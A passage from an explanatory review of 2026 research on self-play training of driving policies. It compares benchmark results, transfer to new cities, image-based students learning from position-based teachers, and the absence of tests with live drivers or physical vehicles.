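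These situations are rare in recordings, but TerraZero's training was full of cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues attribute the high score to this resemblance between the training and the test. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to handle a hazard through practice, but weak evidence about hazards that nobody scripted. Even with the practice, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions on the larger set, which means about 15 collisions in 335 scenes if each counts in full. That rate is more than four times as high as on Val14.

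The SHRED comparison gives some idea of what mixed traffic contributes. In the version where only cars learned, pedestrians followed scripts and there were no cyclists. Letting cars, pedestrians and cyclists all learn raised the score by 13.3 points on the official set and 3.5 on the larger one. The point gains differ because the sets differ in size, but each is equivalent to 11 or 12 scenes going from zero to full marks.

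TerraZero's planner trained with scripted pedestrians and still scored higher than SHRED, though SHRED's main comparison leaves out that result. A rich enough set of scripted hazards may therefore work as well as pedestrians that learn alongside the driver, but neither paper separates their effects.

### Traffic that moves more like people

Mixed traffic also affected how humanlike the driving was. SHRED scored 0.631 for WOSAC realism under the 2023 definitions, nearly the same as TerraZero. Speed was the clearest weakness in GIGAFLOW's traffic, which scored 0.26 on that component, compared with 0.56 for recorded people. SHRED scored 0.35, closing about a third of the gap.

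When Chang and colleagues gave every road user the same reward and movement model, realism fell to 0.604. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler design, because cars used the pedestrian movement model. Under the 2024 definitions, sharing only the movement model lowered realism by 0.003, sharing only the reward lowered it by 0.007, and sharing both lowered it by 0.035.

These scores measure how closely the traffic resembles recordings, and the policy controls all of that traffic, so they don't test whether a person could drive among these cars. Chang and colleagues warn that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out.

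Highways need different training because small steering errors matter more at 40 m/s. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, PHASE, to drive both cars and articulated trucks. Each driver receives a destination, a target speed and a limit on how hard it can accelerate or brake. The policy trained in random traffic on 22 stretches of American highway, each about 500 metres long, without human trajectories.

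They then tested PHASE on 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a set of German highway recordings. It reached its goal without causing a collision in 96.3% of cases. An earlier self-play method by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, retrained on the same synthetic highways, succeeded in 26.6%, or 43.7% with PHASE's network. These results are strong evidence that PHASE is robust to new roads, though the earlier method was designed for city driving and had none of PHASE's highway-specific rewards.

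PHASE also stayed closer to the recorded drivers, deviating by 2.44 metres on average over five seconds, compared with 6.57. In a separate comparison with 33,398 real highway trajectories, Qiu and colleagues used a neural network to summarize each trajectory as a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the simulated and real collections. This distance was 13% smaller for PHASE than for IDM traffic. The gain is modest, but IDM should do best on highways because it models how a car follows another in its lane.

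A higher success rate did not always mean a closer match to the recorded paths. When PHASE was trained with ordinary PPO instead of a more cautious variant, it was closer to them (2.12 metres) but succeeded less often (91.9%).

PHASE's reward also includes a rule that resembles how people usually assign blame for a collision. Only the car behind is penalized, unless the two are nearly side by side. Qiu and colleagues say this was important for stable training. The rule also means that a car that cuts in too sharply is not penalized when the car behind hits it. Copies of the policy can learn to leave more room for such cut-ins, but a human driver might not. The exiD test could not reveal this problem because PHASE drove all the cars.

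### Moving to another city

To test whether a policy depends on the streets it trained on, Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on Waymo scenes and nuPlan cities. The choice of training maps made little difference, even for the policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns. Average realism ranged from 0.720 to 0.731 across the policies, and a separate safety score from 0.722 to 0.740. Each combination of policy and test location covered only about 100 scenes, so small differences could have been missed.

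In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for one whose training had included Singapore. Wu and colleagues call this "emergent" left-hand driving. The result shows that the policy had not memorized a side of the road. However, the map supplies each lane's direction and the reward penalizes driving against it, so keeping left in Singapore takes the same skill as keeping right in Boston. The test measures robustness to a new map and provides little evidence of whether the car yields as local drivers expect.

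*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* starts from a policy that imitates drivers in one city, then retrains it by self-play on the map of another. The method, called NOMAD, places cars on the new map using rough figures for traffic density and speed limits. During retraining, it penalizes divergence from the original policy, measured in the same direction as in human-regularized PPO. Adapting a Boston policy to Singapore took a billion steps, or 72 GPU-hours.

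| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, from Boston | 87% to 94% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore drivers, with actions rounded to the simulator's steps | 88% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's figures are ranges because the balance between success and realism varied during training. Most of the improvement came from keeping cars on the road. They left it in 36% of runs before adaptation and 0.9% afterwards. In the reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, a policy that had not been adapted kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds.

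Cars trained by self-play on Singapore's map without any human data reached nearly every goal, but their realism levelled off lower than with the Boston data, mainly because their speeds and accelerations were less human. The Boston data therefore helped, even though people there drive on the other side of the road. It probably taught the policy how people generally handle a car, since it contains no Singapore customs. The paper lists local driving culture among the things a map can't supply.

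The two studies seem to disagree about whether a policy needs to train on the new map. When NOMAD's self-play used only Boston streets, the policy did markedly worse in Singapore. One likely reason is the anchor, which kept pulling the policy towards the behaviour of people who drive on the right. NOMAD's reward also has no term for lane direction, and its training was less varied than TerraZero's. The studies also use different measures, and TerraZero's transfer scores do not count how many cars arrive, so a policy that hesitated on unfamiliar streets could still score well.

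### Why self-play from images is expensive

A self-play policy that receives exact positions can't drive a car that has only cameras. Engineers could add a separate program that detects objects and passes on their positions, but the policy would act on that program's errors. Training the policy on images from the start avoids this but takes a great deal of computation.

Realistic images are slow to produce. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed at about 175,000 steps a second without images and 30 with realistic ones. At those rates, 25 billion steps would take 40 hours without images and 26 years with them. Simpler images help, but a large image network still has to process every one and then adjust its parameters. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a reward measures only how well things went, so the policy needs billions of steps to work out which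 actions were responsible.

Using a small image network, Rowe and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took about 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same driving score as learning from a teacher that supplies the actions.

### A teacher with exact positions and a student with cameras

Their method confines reinforcement learning to a cheap policy that never handles an image.

1. **Train the teacher.** A policy with 2.7 million parameters learns by GIGAFLOW-style self-play from exact positions, for 25 billion steps. Its streets and starting positions come from nuPlan recordings. The policy drives the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded paths.
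2. **Train the student on simple pictures.** A simulator called Gigapixel draws each car's view with boxes for road users, flat strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. The student drives every car. At each point the simulator makes a copy of the scene, lets the teacher drive on from there, and uses the teacher's path as the answer the student should have given. This takes 150 million steps.
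3. **Adapt the student to real images.** Each training example pairs a camera image with a Gigapixel drawing of the same moment. The half of the network that plans stays fixed. The half that processes images learns to produce the same internal signals from the photograph as from the drawing.

In the second step, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim d_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\text{image}_i),\ \tau_i\big)\Big]$$

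Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\tau_i$ is the teacher's path for car *i*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the student's plan is from that path. The important term is $d_\theta$, the mix of scenes that arise when the student drives all the cars. If the student drifts out of its lane, the teacher provides a path back from that position, a correction that ordinary imitation of recorded human driving lacks.

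Rowe and colleagues tested the result on two benchmarks made from real streets. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets as realistic 3D scenes in which the car can drive freely. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan made from a camera image, then repeats this from shifted positions in a second stage. The table compares three ways of training the same network, DrivoR.

| Training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM overall | NAVSIM, shifted positions |
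|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 35.7 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| Imitation with added simulated recoveries | 38.1 | 54.7 | 64.6 |
| Gigapixel, no human trajectories as targets | 38.5 | 50.1 | 63.5 |

HUGSIM tests perception and robustness together, while NAVSIM tests perception and short-term planning. Neither tests human compatibility. Self-play matched or beat plain imitation on both, but imitation with recovery data beat self-play on NAVSIM. The main benefit may therefore come from practising recoveries rather than from self-play itself.

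An ablation with a simpler version of the network supports the same conclusion. On HUGSIM, this network scored 18.6 when it copied the teacher from fixed examples, 30.1 when it drove one car and received corrections, and 33.2 when it drove all the cars. Most of the gain came from correcting the student's own mistakes. The last 3.1 points may come from livelier traffic or from having more examples, since every car supplies one.

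The third step was sensitive to changes in its setup. The score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 without matching internal signals, and to 15.8 when the planning half could change as well.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, with the most hostile traffic, the Gigapixel driver scored 21.6 and the imitation driver 32.5. The imitation driver's speed helped it outrun attackers, but across the whole test it hit things at 5.3 m/s on average, against 2.0 m/s for the Gigapixel driver. Xiong and colleagues later found that a car that accelerates straight ahead and never reacts scores 0.227 in these scenes (on a scale where 1 is perfect), more than any policy that does react. Some scenes contain cars that pass through each other or hit the tested car whatever it does, so a low score there is poor evidence that a policy lacks robustness.

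Xiong and colleagues skip the simplified pictures and connect a ready-made image network directly to a TerraZero policy, training only a small adapter between them. Their driver scored 0.518 on the 345 HUGSIM scenes that Rowe and colleagues also used, compared with 0.385 for Gigapixel and 0.466 for *DriveZero*. The comparison somewhat favours their driver because about 300,000 of its training images came from the test scenes, though those images covered only 10% of the routes. The scorer also evaluated a substitute plan, a gentle stop after the first step, which always passes the comfort check.

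On NAVSIM, a planning version trained only on the official training images scored 59.4, ahead of *DriveZero* (57.1) and Gigapixel (50.1). On the full HUGSIM set of 436 scenes, the camera driver achieved 97.5% of the score of its teacher, which was given exact positions. This suggests that most of the remaining failures come from the teacher's driving or the test rather than from camera perception.

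### Learning only from what is visible

A teacher that receives exact positions can respond to cars hidden behind buildings. The student's images don't show those cars, so the student has to copy decisions based on information it doesn't have.

Suppose a car approaches a blind corner, and a hidden vehicle is coming in one case out of 20. Driving through quickly scores 1 if the road is clear and −20 if it is not, while slowing down always scores 0.7. The teacher can see the hidden vehicle, so it slows down when one is coming and drives quickly otherwise. The student cannot tell the two cases apart. If it copies the teacher's frequencies, it drives quickly 95% of the time whether or not a vehicle is coming, and its average score is slightly below zero. A driver that learned from its own view would always slow down and score 0.7.

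Yin and colleagues trained such a driver, called Alberti, in their Pictura simulator. It learns without a teacher, using ordinary PPO on four simple drawn views of 96 by 54 pixels each. A purpose-built renderer runs at up to 500,000 steps a second on one GPU, which made 50 billion steps of self-play practical.

They then removed nearby road users from frozen scenes 88,000 times and measured how much each policy's inclination to brake changed. Removing a fully hidden road user had no effect on Alberti but did affect a policy trained on exact positions. At blind corners, Alberti approached more slowly whether or not a car was coming, while the other policy sped up when the hidden road was empty. GIGAFLOW's drivers also receive the positions of road users behind buildings, which is a reason to doubt that their caution would carry over to a car with cameras.

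Alberti's limited view leads to more infractions. On CARLA's maps, it drove 11.6 km between infractions, compared with 27.0 km for a similar policy that received positions but not other cars' speeds. Much of the difference came from running red lights, which cover only a few pixels in Alberti's images.

On Waymo's street layouts, the order reversed. Alberti reached 86% of its goals and collided in 0.6% of cases, while the policy with full information reached 72% and collided in 1.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the images, which look similar on synthetic and real maps, while numerical distances and speeds differ more. But the full-information policy was weak, leaving the road in 6.7% of cases. GIGAFLOW did so in only 0.43% of Waymax scenes, so policies that use exact positions can transfer better than this one did.

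These results concern robustness to new maps and a restricted view, with copies of the policy driving the other cars. Alberti has not yet used real camera images, which Yin and colleagues leave to future work. They suggest adapting it much as Rowe and colleagues adapted their student.

### Tests on roads and with live drivers

None of these 2026 studies reports a test on a physical vehicle or with a live human driver, on a road or in a driving simulator. Wu and colleagues list transfer to physical vehicles as future work, and Chang and colleagues say they did not evaluate real-world driving. Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play had shown "promising transfer to real-world driving", but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose method they build on, tested only in simulation.

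Real camera images do not fill this gap. In NAVSIM, the car never carries out its plan on a road, and in HUGSIM, software controls the other cars. A policy can recognize every vehicle in an image and still misjudge what the drivers will do next.

Xiaomi uses a self-play policy for its real cars and the Tartu team hopes to do the same, but deciding to use a policy doesn't show how people respond to it.

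Researchers could first test human compatibility directly without a real car or risk to anyone. PufferDrive's browser demo already puts visitors among self-play cars, so they could record who yields when a visitor and a policy reach a junction together. The study could be small, since the *Overcooked* and Hanabi experiments needed no more than 60 people each.
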